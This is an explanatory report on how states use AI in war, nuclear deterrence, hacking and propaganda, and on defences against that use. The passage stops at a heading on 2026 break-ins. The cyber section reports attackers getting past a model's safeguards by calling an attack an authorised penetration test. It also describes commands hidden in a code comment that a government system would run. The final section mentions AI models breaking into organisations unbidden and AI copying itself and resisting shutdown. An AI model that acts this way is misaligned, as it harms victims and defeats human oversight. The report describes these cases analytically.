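But Ukraine also uses AI guidance and is testing drones that choose their own targets in Crimea, Meduza reported. AI guidance spread slowly at first. Of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000, or 0.5%, definitely used it. Russia's most ambitious project is the AI-controlled swarms that the drone maker Kronshtadt has promoted since 2021. Bondar found no sign that any had reached the battlefield, and by August 2025 the company was close to bankruptcy.

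The West cannot easily stop Russia from getting AI components for its drones. American companies made more than half of the 705 AI-related components that investigators identified in Russian drones. Nvidia does not sell its minicomputer in Russia, but buyers can get it from resellers. Export controls may slow the training of leading models, but they do little to stop individual small chips from reaching drone workshops.

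In the winter of 2022–23, Russian missiles and long-range drones left Ukrainians with rolling blackouts for months, which no cyberattack has done. Russia's long-range drones were not yet known to use AI. The first of its Shahed attack drones with a camera and an AI module appeared in June 2025, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. If AI improves the drones' aim, Russia could do the same damage with fewer of them, or hit transformers that are hard to replace.

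McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will soon operate on one battlefield. At present, each pilot can fly only a limited number of drones. If pilots were no longer needed, the number of drones in use would depend on factory output, which would favour whichever country could build the most.

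### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The countries did not commit to making it binding. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 128 countries that have ratified the convention make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

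Russia prevented formal negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The United States also opposed binding rules, preferring to let each state set its own controls in line with the existing laws of war, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

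*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and about a dozen against. The opponents include several of the countries most likely to build these weapons. A treaty would also be hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell from the outside what a drone's software will do. Russia's V2U shows that the visible difference between a drone with an operator and one without may be a modem.

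### What China is building

China's armed forces want to use AI for much the same jobs, and also for planning. Reuters reported in 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's model and can drive itself on combat-support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. This comparison doesn't measure the quality of the plans.

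Most public evidence about China comes from contracts, parades and research papers, which show what the army wants and what companies hope to sell it. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it lacks the combat footage that Russia now uses to train its systems. CSIS found that since 2025 Russia has systematically collected drone video and records of what each strike achieved. China could learn from Russia's experience if Moscow shares it, but footage of Ukrainian fields would be of limited help in finding ships in the Taiwan Strait.

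China's clearest advantage is its factories. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, and a war could use up millions of drones a year. Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that winning future wars will take networks, industry and doctrine as well as drones. China has the industry, but nobody knows how well its commanders would use AI in combat.

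### Taiwan: coercion without a war

A stronger army can win concessions without fighting if its opponent expects to lose. Suppose Taiwan's leaders value keeping their self-government at 100 points and expect a war to do 40 points of damage, whoever wins. With a 70% chance of holding out, fighting is worth 0.7 × 100 − 40 = 30 points to them, so they would refuse an offer of limited autonomy under Beijing that they value at 20. If Chinese AI cut their chance of holding out to 50%, fighting would be worth only 10 points, and they would prefer the offer. The numbers are invented, and leaders do not calculate this explicitly, but a change in the expected outcome of a war can change policy before any war begins.

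If Taiwan made concessions under that kind of threat, the harm would be severe, because Beijing would hold a lasting veto over the elected government's foreign policy. Beijing would also gain leverage over other democracies, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

American intelligence agencies think Beijing would prefer to get Taiwan without a war and has no immediate timetable for unification, according to The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) quotes their view that Chinese officials know an invasion by sea would "carry a high risk of failure". A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, Taipei Times (2026) reported. Both assessments can be true, because an army can prepare for a war its leaders hope to avoid.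 The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argued that the agencies were understating China's Taiwan strategy.

A blockade might be China's most effective threat against Taiwan. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025) describes 26 war games and found that energy was Taiwan's greatest weakness. If no fuel got through, natural gas, which produces nearly half of the island's electricity, would run out in about ten days, and coal in about seven weeks. AI could help China track hundreds of merchant ships, keep drones on patrol and find American warships far out at sea, and hackers could add to the disruption. But China already has the world's largest navy by number of ships, and could begin a blockade without AI.

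AI also helps the defenders. Ships crossing the strait, which is at least 130 kilometres wide, are large and exposed, whereas soldiers can hide cheap drones all over Taiwan. That should increase the invader's losses, though it would do less to keep fuel arriving. Threats based on software are also harder to judge than threats based on visible weapons such as aircraft carriers, because Taiwan cannot see how good a Chinese targeting model is. If Taiwan underestimates the model, it may refuse a demand it would otherwise have accepted, which could lead to a war that the threat was meant to avoid.

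### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Countries therefore hide some of their nuclear weapons on submarines or on trucks that keep moving. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were making these weapons easier to find and destroy. AI could make them even easier to find by searching more satellite images than any team of analysts could, or by picking out the faint sound of a submarine. A state that could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons could threaten that rival without fear of nuclear retaliation.

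But the attacker has to destroy nearly all of them at once. Suppose ten missile submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, which leaves about a two-in-three chance that at least one survives. A single American missile submarine carries around 90 warheads. Even with a 99% chance of sinking each submarine, the attacker would face nearly a one-in-ten chance of retaliation. This calculation assumes that each submarine's fate is independent, which would not be true if a new sensor exposed them all.

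Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence, for reasons like these. Seawater hides submarines by blocking most light and radio waves, and AI can't find a signal that no sensor picked up. The side hiding its weapons can also use AI, for example to design better decoys or work out when satellites are overhead. And an attacker can never rehearse the whole strike.

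The more immediate danger may be that the weaker side attacks early out of fear. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation pointed out in 2018 that AI can be destabilising even if it does not work, as long as a rival believes it does. North Korea's small arsenal relies heavily on missiles carried by trucks and trains, which are easier to find than American submarines. A 2022 North Korean law orders an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. The better American AI gets at finding launchers, the more reason Pyongyang has to fire early, and South Korea and Japan would be the nearest targets.

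### Minutes to decide

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. AI could sort warning signals faster and give leaders more time to think, but it could also produce a convincing false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported several American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a mistake, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. A model trained on past data would have no examples of a real attack, and a tired officer might struggle to overrule it.

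Language models may also give bad advice. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases some used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and no government is known to have given a language model control of its missiles.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not provide for inspections, and it does not cover AI that filters what leaders see before they decide. A president could therefore give the order personally while relying entirely on information from an AI system.

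### Russian and North Korean biological and chemical weapons

The U.S. State Department concluded in 2024 that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, which the Biological Weapons Convention forbids. The department raised concerns about Chinese research with possible weapons uses but did not say that China has such a programme now. All three governments deny wrongdoing, and the department published little of its evidence.

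There is more public evidence about chemical weapons. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, which later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. North Korean agents had the leader's half-brother, Kim Jong-nam, killed with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops.

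The US intelligence agencies' 2024 annual threat report raised the hypothetical possibility of AI helping to develop new chemical weapons, according to Defense One (2026). A new chemical weapon would add little for a state that already has working nerve agents. In the known cases, Russia and North Korea used small amounts of these agents, and the limits on their use were political.

### Would AI help a state's scientists?

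AI models can answer many difficult questions about biology. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical laboratory problems that are hard to solve by looking them up. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the test.

A beginner who has the answers may still be unable to do the laboratory work. The research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt harmless biology tasks. Half the participants had AI models from mid-2025, and half had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that about 5% of the AI group finished the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the others. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the difference could have been due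 to chance. Models have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with one today.

Both studies are more informative about amateurs than about states. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme without AI, employing tens of thousands of people. AI might give amateurs a small chance of success where they had none before, but it would mostly save time for a state with trained scientists, laboratories and decades of records. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy made the same distinction. The company tightened safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. The policy set a higher threshold for substantially helping a state programme, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 had not reached it.

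However, a small improvement could matter more to experts than a large one would to amateurs, because experts can tell a good answer from a bad one and have the equipment to act on it. Specialised models that help scientists design molecules may also be more useful to a professional team than a chatbot is. North Korea might gain the most of the three states, because its scientists have few foreign colleagues to ask. But in her history of the Soviet and other programmes, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that poor management and the difficulty of passing on hands-on skills held them back more than a lack of written knowledge did. AI does little to fix an organisation so secretive that scientists in different laboratories cannot talk to one another.

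### Why states hold back

Even with AI's help, a state still has to decide to use a chemical or biological weapon, and a large attack on a NATO country would risk war with a nuclear-armed alliance. Deterrence works less well against small attacks, such as the 2018 Salisbury poisoning, or when nobody can tell who was responsible. The origin of an outbreak can be hard to establish, and governments still disagree about how the COVID-19 pandemic began.

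A contagious disease would spread beyond the target country. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people nearby, even though it hardly ever spreads between people. A disease that did spread could kill far more of the attacker's own citizens and those of its allies. North Korea's leaders were so afraid of COVID-19 that they kept the country's borders almost completely closed for more than three years, at great cost to its economy. They have strong reasons not to start an epidemic, at least as long as they expect to stay in power.

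## Which defences reduce the damage?

Fear of starting a war may deter states from the worst attacks, but it does little to stop break-ins, thefts and forged news stories. Democracies also try to keep powerful AI away from attackers, secure their own systems, punish the states responsible and prepare voters for propaganda. The evidence is strongest for routine security measures, such as installing software fixes quickly and requiring a second check at login. It is much weaker for restrictions on AI models and threats of retaliation, although these get more attention.

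### Closing accounts

An AI company that finds hackers among its customers can close their accounts, warn their victims and publish what it has learned. After Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign of 2025, it spent about ten days tracing the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. These measures are inexpensive, and closing the accounts interrupts any attack that depends on the company's model.

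But a banned user can switch to another model. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and Vapor Panda ran its agents mostly on DeepSeek, which no American company can switch off. Sometimes nobody knows which company to contact. In July 2026 up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking the Taiwanese government. They mapped 21 of its systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Lee. Dream, the Israeli security company that described the attack, could not determine which model the agents used.

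The attackers got round that model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorised penetration test. Genuine testers describe their work in the same words, so a company that refused all such requests would also turn away people who find flaws for defenders. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, because a company can catch spies only by inspecting what its customers write.

Public reports and warnings to victims may do more good than banning attackers from an AI model. A ministry that learns of a break-in can change its passwords, which helps even if the hackers switch to another model.

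### Holding back the strongest models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The thousands of software flaws they found are the best evidence that restricted release can help. It is unclear how many attacks the programme prevented, because nobody knows which of those flaws hackers would have found.

Defenders' head start lasts only a few months, until open-weight models catch up. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a surge in AI-powered defence during a narrow "defenders' window" (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). Many of them sell AI or security products, but the measured lag of open-weight models supports their claim that the window is short.

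Restricting a model to approved users also keeps it from defenders who have not been approved. In June 2026 an American ban stopped all foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models while British officials were using such models to look for flaws in government software. It was unclear how the ban would affect that work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (2026).

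### Is the American framework a licence?

That ban came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a new model is a "covered frontier model". According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the government then gets the model for 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier plan. After that, the developer can give it to "trusted partners" chosen jointly with the government. The order does not define a trusted partner or say when everyone else may use the model. It describes the framework as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement.

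On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from the public until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), an American legal institute, called the ban chaotic. Two weeks after the ban began, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should "become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

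In July the Trump administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a wider launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that officials also began deciding who could use restricted models, a choice the companies had previously made. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

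A licensing system would legally require companies to get permission first, and the order does not. According to the Just Security article, courts would have blocked a mandatory system because the order cites no law that would allow one. But the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that OpenAI complied after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the system licensing in practice. They are probably right about its effect, because a company that has watched the government take a rival's product off the market will treat a request as an order. So far, though, the evidence for this is one forced withdrawal and one request.

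The critics object for different reasons. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that vetting would slow progress and protect established companies from new ones. Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls the framework useful but argues that it should have been mandatory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls this system arbitrary. The newsletter suspects that the June ban had more to do with the administration's long feud with Anthropic, which had sought limits on military uses of Claude.

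That suspicion is hard to test because the administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress argues, in a piece by Conner, that without public rules a president could give one party early access to a powerful model before an election. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it lets companies share them with foreign governments.

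The framework does not apply to models that Chinese companies release for anyone to download, which is a more basic limit on its use as a defence against hostile states. Thirty days of early access could still help if officials used the time to find and repair flaws. In July the White House opened a clearinghouse where companies can share information about such flaws, but it has published no results showing how much the clearinghouse helps.

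### Known flaws and stolen passwords

Attackers with powerful AI seldom need to look for flaws that nobody else knows about, though they could. According to the NCSC review that Martin described, even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that already have a fix. In the agency's previous review, three known flaws accounted for 29 of the incidents it handled, CPO Magazine reported. That was about 7% of the year's total.

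Exploiting a known software flaw takes much less effort than finding an unknown one, and using an unknown flaw may reveal it to defenders. A stolen password is easier still to use, because the intruder looks like an employee and there is no faulty code to repair.

Even owners who could install a fix at once have a financial reason to wait, because they pay for the work while customers and suppliers bear part of the loss if an attack succeeds. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that companies know how to build secure products but don't have enough commercial reason to do so. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause.

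AI makes delays in installing security fixes more dangerous. Suppose a company takes 60 days to install a fix and attackers take 30 days to turn that fix into a working attack. The company is exposed for 30 days. If AI lets the attackers do it in one day, the company is exposed for 59 days. To get back to 30 days of exposure, it would have to install the fix in 31 days.

Sean Cairncross, the American national cyber director, said that AI has exposed old problems rather than created new ones, and he stressed basic security (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). Good evidence supports some of those basics. In 2019 Google researchers found that a login code sent by text message stopped every automated attempt to take over an account, 96% of mass phishing attacks and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. Security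 keys, small devices that a user plugs in, stopped all three kinds of attack. State hackers usually pick their targets, so the 76% figure matters most to a ministry, which should buy the keys. Even a key does little when an employee runs malware on a computer that is already logged in, as happened at Binance.

### What Britain's AI defences have found

Britain has published more than most countries about using AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Its main effort, Project DROMOS, began with a month of weekly hackathons at nine government organisations. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how officials used leading models to search code the government had already made public.

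One team passed each project through six AI stages, each checking the work of the one before. A person then verified the findings line by line. In one important digital service, the team found that a stranger could hide commands in a comment on a proposed code change and the government's automated system would run them. Those commands might have stolen the passwords stored there.

Chapman (2026), in *Project Dromos*, gives the totals from two pilots, and Martin the budgets for the two larger programmes.

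| Programme | Money | What it does | Published results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot | £13,000 in model fees | Searches public code | 407 findings |
| Both pilots | No total published | Searched 548 code repositories in 18 departments | 1,352 findings |
| Expansion of DROMOS | £24 million | Extends the search to more systems | None |
| NERV Centre | £70 million | Looks for flaws across critical infrastructure and the economy | None |
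| Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | Uses AI agents to detect and block attacks | None |

The first pilot cost about £32 in model fees per finding. That is cheap, but it excludes staff time, and some of the findings were already known. The government says it fixed every critical flaw from the two pilots and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. It has not said how many of the 1,352 findings were critical, so the total is a poor measure of how much safer the departments are.

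The pilot teams found that many models performed about equally well, and that how people organised the search mattered more than which model they used. This is good news for defenders who cannot get the most restricted models, but it also means a hostile state could search the same public code with a model it has downloaded.

People who can check and repair flaws are scarcer than AI that can find them. AI agents produced possible flaws far faster than staff could verify them, and the Centre warns in its report that "finding isn't the same as fixing". In January 2025 Britain's National Audit Office reported that one in three government cybersecurity jobs was vacant or filled by temporary staff. It also found that the government did not know how vulnerable at least 228 old systems were. Funding more searches would achieve little if those jobs stayed empty.

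In late November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, took some systems offline as a precaution after an attack. There were signs that the attackers may have used AI, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham ordered a review of the government's defences. The government has not said whether DROMOS had examined the affected systems, so the attack does not prove that the project failed.

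Cyber Shield is more ambitious. The NCSC will provide the platform and information about threats, and security companies and open-source developers will build agents that work inside organisations across the country. An agent must be able to cut a connection within seconds to stop a fast attack, but a mistake could cut off a hospital. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, with no attacker involved. A national network of agents would need limits on how much it can disconnect at once.

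The two larger programmes together cost £130 million, so preventing 1% of the £14.7 billion that British organisations lose each year would pay for both. But Galbraith (2026) argues in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that success will depend on execution as well as technology. Kelly (2026) reports in *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* that a House of Lords committee has already criticised the government's preparations.

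### Punishing attackers

A government that knows who attacked it can name the attackers, charge them, freeze their money or disrupt their equipment. On 26 August 2026 the U.S. Justice Department seized the web addresses behind QScan, a Chinese platform for scanning targets, and QTRouter, which relayed traffic to hide where it came from. Lee reports that the hackers' company worked for clients including China's Ministry of State Security and its army. The hackers' target list included NASA and the Senate, and they had tried to scan an American election system in June. They had been operating since May 2018, eight years before the seizure.

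Attackers can also rebuild the networks that defenders disrupt. In the winter of 2023–24 the FBI removed Volt Typhoon's malware from hundreds of American routers that the group used to disguise its traffic. Within a year the security company SecurityScorecard reported that the group was restoring the network. Disruption delays attackers, but AI agents that set up new servers and rewrite malware may shorten the delay.

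Indictments put evidence on the record and make travel risky for the accused, but they rarely lead to a trial because Russia and China do not hand over their officers. Financial measures work better against North Korea, which has to move its money through systems that other people control. Binance and others froze or intercepted about 45% of the money from the October theft.

Threats have sometimes changed a state's behaviour. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets, and the next year it prepared sanctions shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington. Xi and Barack Obama then agreed that neither government would support hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen steeply since mid-2014. Xi's reorganisation of the army during those years may explain much of the fall,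 and Chinese commercial spying later revived.

### Can threats deter cheap attacks?

AI weakens deterrence by making attacks cheaper and harder to trace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spying operation costs $100,000 and steals secrets worth $150,000. The victim has a 10% chance of identifying the attacker and imposing a $1 million penalty, so the expected penalty is $100,000. The attacker would lose $50,000 on average, which is a reason not to attack. If AI cuts the cost to $10,000 and the chance of a penalty to 5%, the expected penalty falls to $50,000 and the attacker would gain $90,000 on average. The victim would have to raise the penalty above $2.8 million to deter the same operation.

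Few governments will impose penalties like that for ordinary spying, partly because they spy too. No government could respond to every intrusion attempt either. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.63 million a day in 2025, up from 2.4 million in 2024, according to Lee.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that large attacks are easier to attribute than small ones, because complex attacks leave more evidence and victims investigate harder when the stakes are high. AI weakens part of this argument, since sophistication is no longer good evidence that a state was responsible. But context would still help identify the attacker. If American ports and power stations failed in the first week of a war over Taiwan, China would be the obvious suspect, and the US government might not wait for forensic proof.

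Deterrence probably works best against attacks that could cause severe harm and worst against the spying and theft that AI makes cheapest. Governments can do more against spying and theft by reducing what the attacker gains. For example, a security key that keeps an intruder out leaves him with nothing, even if no one identifies him.

### Warnings, lessons and platform rules

Defences against propaganda depend on exposing forgeries quickly and on people trusting the warnings. In October 2024 a fake video seemed to show a worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump. County officials called it a fake within hours, and three federal agencies blamed Russia the next day. Speed matters because forgeries get much of their audience early. The false video of James Talarico got about two-thirds of its views within a day. But nobody measured how many people the Bucks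 County warnings reached, or how many believed them.

Taiwan counts votes in public, which makes some false claims of fraud easy to check. Poll workers hold up each paper ballot as they count it, and anyone can film them. After the presidential election of January 2024, the election commission and independent fact-checkers could explain what videos presented as evidence of fraud really showed, and voters did not have to rely on the government's word. The losing candidates conceded the same evening. They might have done so anyway, but a public count makes it harder for a losing candidate to dispute the result.

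Finnish schools teach children to question what they read from an early age. Finland has repeatedly come first in the Media Literacy Index of the Open Society Institute in Sofia, but the index combines education, press freedom and trust, so it does not measure what the lessons achieve. Experiments are better evidence of that. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues found that a short list of tips improved Americans' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 26.5%, while the same approach had no effect in a mostly rural part of India. Experiments by Emma Hoes and colleagues showed that such lessons can also make people doubt true statements.

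Moldova targeted the payments behind election interference. In October 2024 its police said that a network run by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman, had sent $15 million to more than 130,000 people in one month, or about $115 each, to influence the coming votes. Police raided suspected organisers before the next election and fined people who had sold their votes. We can't know how much this contributed to the government's victory in 2025, but tracing payments has an advantage over removing posts because officials don't have to decide which opinions are false.

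Platforms can limit the spread of propaganda. In April 2023 Twitter, now X, removed its labels from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. NewsGuard found that likes and reposts for their English-language accounts rose by 70% over the next 90 days. Twitter had also stopped limiting how often it recommended such accounts, so the labels alone may have done little. Labels also would not cover fake personas, which hide their links to a state.

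The European Union requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover if they fail to do so. It opened a case against TikTok in December 2024, too late to protect Romania's presidential election, which a Romanian court had annulled eleven days earlier.

### The American retreat

The United States has dismantled much of its defences against foreign influence. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The cybersecurity agency CISA suspended staff who worked on election disinformation and cut funding for a centre that shared threat information with election officials. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda, and in August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced cuts to a similar centre.

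The administration gave two main reasons: saving resources and preventing abuses of power, including censorship. Bondi wanted to free people for more pressing work and end "risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion". Rubio said the State Department office had cost taxpayers more than $50 million a year and helped silence Americans it was supposed to serve. Gabbard called the intelligence centre redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify censorship.

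*Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that states and technology companies said they were getting less help from the federal government before the 2026 midterms. A university researcher provided the attribution of the Talarico videos that NPR reported. Such researchers can be fast and accurate, but they cannot intercept Russian communications, and election officials may not know whom to call late at night. The federal retreat led to no known disaster in 2026, but it left voters with fewer official warnings about forgeries and more reason to rely on people outside the government.

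### When the defence does the damage

The administration's complaint about censorship has a factual basis. In October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, son of the Democratic candidate. Fearing foreign influence, Twitter blocked links to the article and Facebook limited its spread. Fifty-one former intelligence officials wrote that the story had the marks of a Russian operation. Other newspapers later confirmed that many of the emails were genuine.

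Defenders of the old system reply that most of its work involved sharing information, and that companies made their own decisions about posts. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a case that accused federal officials of pressuring platforms, because the plaintiffs could not show that they had a right to sue, so it did not decide whether the officials had gone too far. A government could reduce the danger by publishing its requests to platforms and limiting its warnings to who is behind a post, without requesting its removal. These limits would have allowed the Bucks County warning, but they would not have prevented the mistake over the laptop, because the 51 officials had already left government and spoke for themselves.

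Control over AI models creates a similar danger. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a White House that can delay a model could demand changes to the model's answers about politics. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should protect free speech, even though it is unclear whether the weights themselves count as speech. Public criteria, short deadlines and a right to go to court would answer much of this objection, but the United States has published none of these for its framework.

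Defensive AI can also become surveillance. An agent that looks for intruders in a hospital's network may have to read staff messages and see patient records, and Cyber Shield could put such agents in organisations all over Britain. Keeping the data inside each organisation and sending only signs of an attack to the NCSC would limit the surveillance, but it would make attacks that spread across many victims somewhat harder to detect.

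Annulling an election is the most drastic defence. In Romania, the court's annulment, not the TikTok campaign, moved the case up to the serious step on the scale of harm. The court's defenders can reply that a president who won through an illegal secret campaign might have done more lasting damage and would have been very hard to remove. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, accepted that courts may cancel an election in exceptional cases. But it said they should explain precisely how the violations could have changed the result, and should not rely on classified intelligence alone.

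The Romanian court never gave a convincing estimate of how many votes the campaign had won, and perhaps nobody could have. Election officials could have investigated the paid promotion of Georgescu before anyone voted. That smaller intervention might have spared the court from having to decide whether to annul the election.

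## How does misuse by states compare with AI acting on its own?

Closing accounts, indicting officers and freezing stolen money are meant to stop people who want to do harm, but in 2026 AI models also broke into real organisations when nobody wanted them to. States that use AI on purpose have done far more damage so far. However, the accidents stayed small partly because the models were not capable of more, and their capabilities are growing quickly.

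### Whose aims does the harm serve?

Grace (2020) explains in *Misalignment and misuse* that people often sort AI disasters by who wanted them. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its makers did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it, and it happened through error.

Grace doubts that real cases will fit these categories. Her example is Bob, who could buy an AI system that plans business strategy and would make his business thrive instead of struggle. He suspects that if people keep making choices like this, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys one anyway. The resulting future serves the AI systems' strange aims, but it comes about only because people like Bob knowingly chose it.

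Bob accepts the outcome without wanting it, so he doesn't quite fit Grace's own definition of misuse. A state that breaks into a ministry wants the harm, so her puzzle matters less for Russian or Chinese spying than for a company that releases a risky model because customers will pay for it.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes such companies better. Governments fight misuse by changing a malicious person's motives or access, and companies prevent accidents by making engineers more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a risk "structural" if it would stay about the same whatever any one person did, because it comes from the situation everyone is in. Their example is Europe's railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables pushed governments to mobilise quickly and completely. This may have helped turn a crisis into a war, although the trains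 ran as intended.

In this section, AI acts "on its own" only when it does something its developers and users did not want, not whenever it acts without supervision. The Russian drones that apparently chose their own target at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia did roughly what the army sent them to do, so the attack was state misuse.

### Seven differences

| | Misuse by states | AI acting on its own |
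|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm | A government or a group working for it | Nobody, in the known cases; in the feared ones, the AI system |
| Whether threats deter it | Often for severe attacks, seldom for spying and theft | Threats may deter careless companies, but probably not the AI |
| Evidence so far | Many campaigns, though it is often unclear how much AI added | A small number of break-ins, mostly during tests |
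| Likely worst case | A lost war, a nuclear exchange or an epidemic | Permanent loss of human control, which some experts think could end in extinction |
| Whether recovery is possible | Usually, except after conquest or mass death | Easy today, perhaps impossible with far more capable systems |
| Warning time | Months before an ability spreads, and often a visible political crisis | Uncertain, because tests can miss the problem |
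| Who can prevent it | Thousands of possible victims, and their governments | Mostly the few companies that train the strongest models |

Threats deter only those who understand them and have something to lose. Russian generals can weigh causing a blackout in Warsaw against the risk of retaliation. If an AI model caused one on its own, no court could indict the model, but governments can fine the company that built it, which gives the company a reason to be careful.

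The worst cases are hard to compare because neither has happened. For AI acting on its own, the best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. Other respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second scenario is included in the first, so it cannot be more likely. The figures show that many experts take the danger seriously, but they are of little use as measurements.

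Recovery depends on whether people can still switch the system off. Companies can do this today, but they might not be able to if a system could copy itself beyond their reach, earn money, rent computers and resist attempts to stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately because monitoring that catches a problem after a day is adequate only if the damage can still be undone.

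AI acting on its own looks easier to prevent than misuse by states, because a handful of companies train the strongest models, whereas every water utility has to protect itself from hackers. But an open-weight model usually reaches a similar level within months, and prevention then also depends on everyone who downloads it.

### The break-ins of 2026

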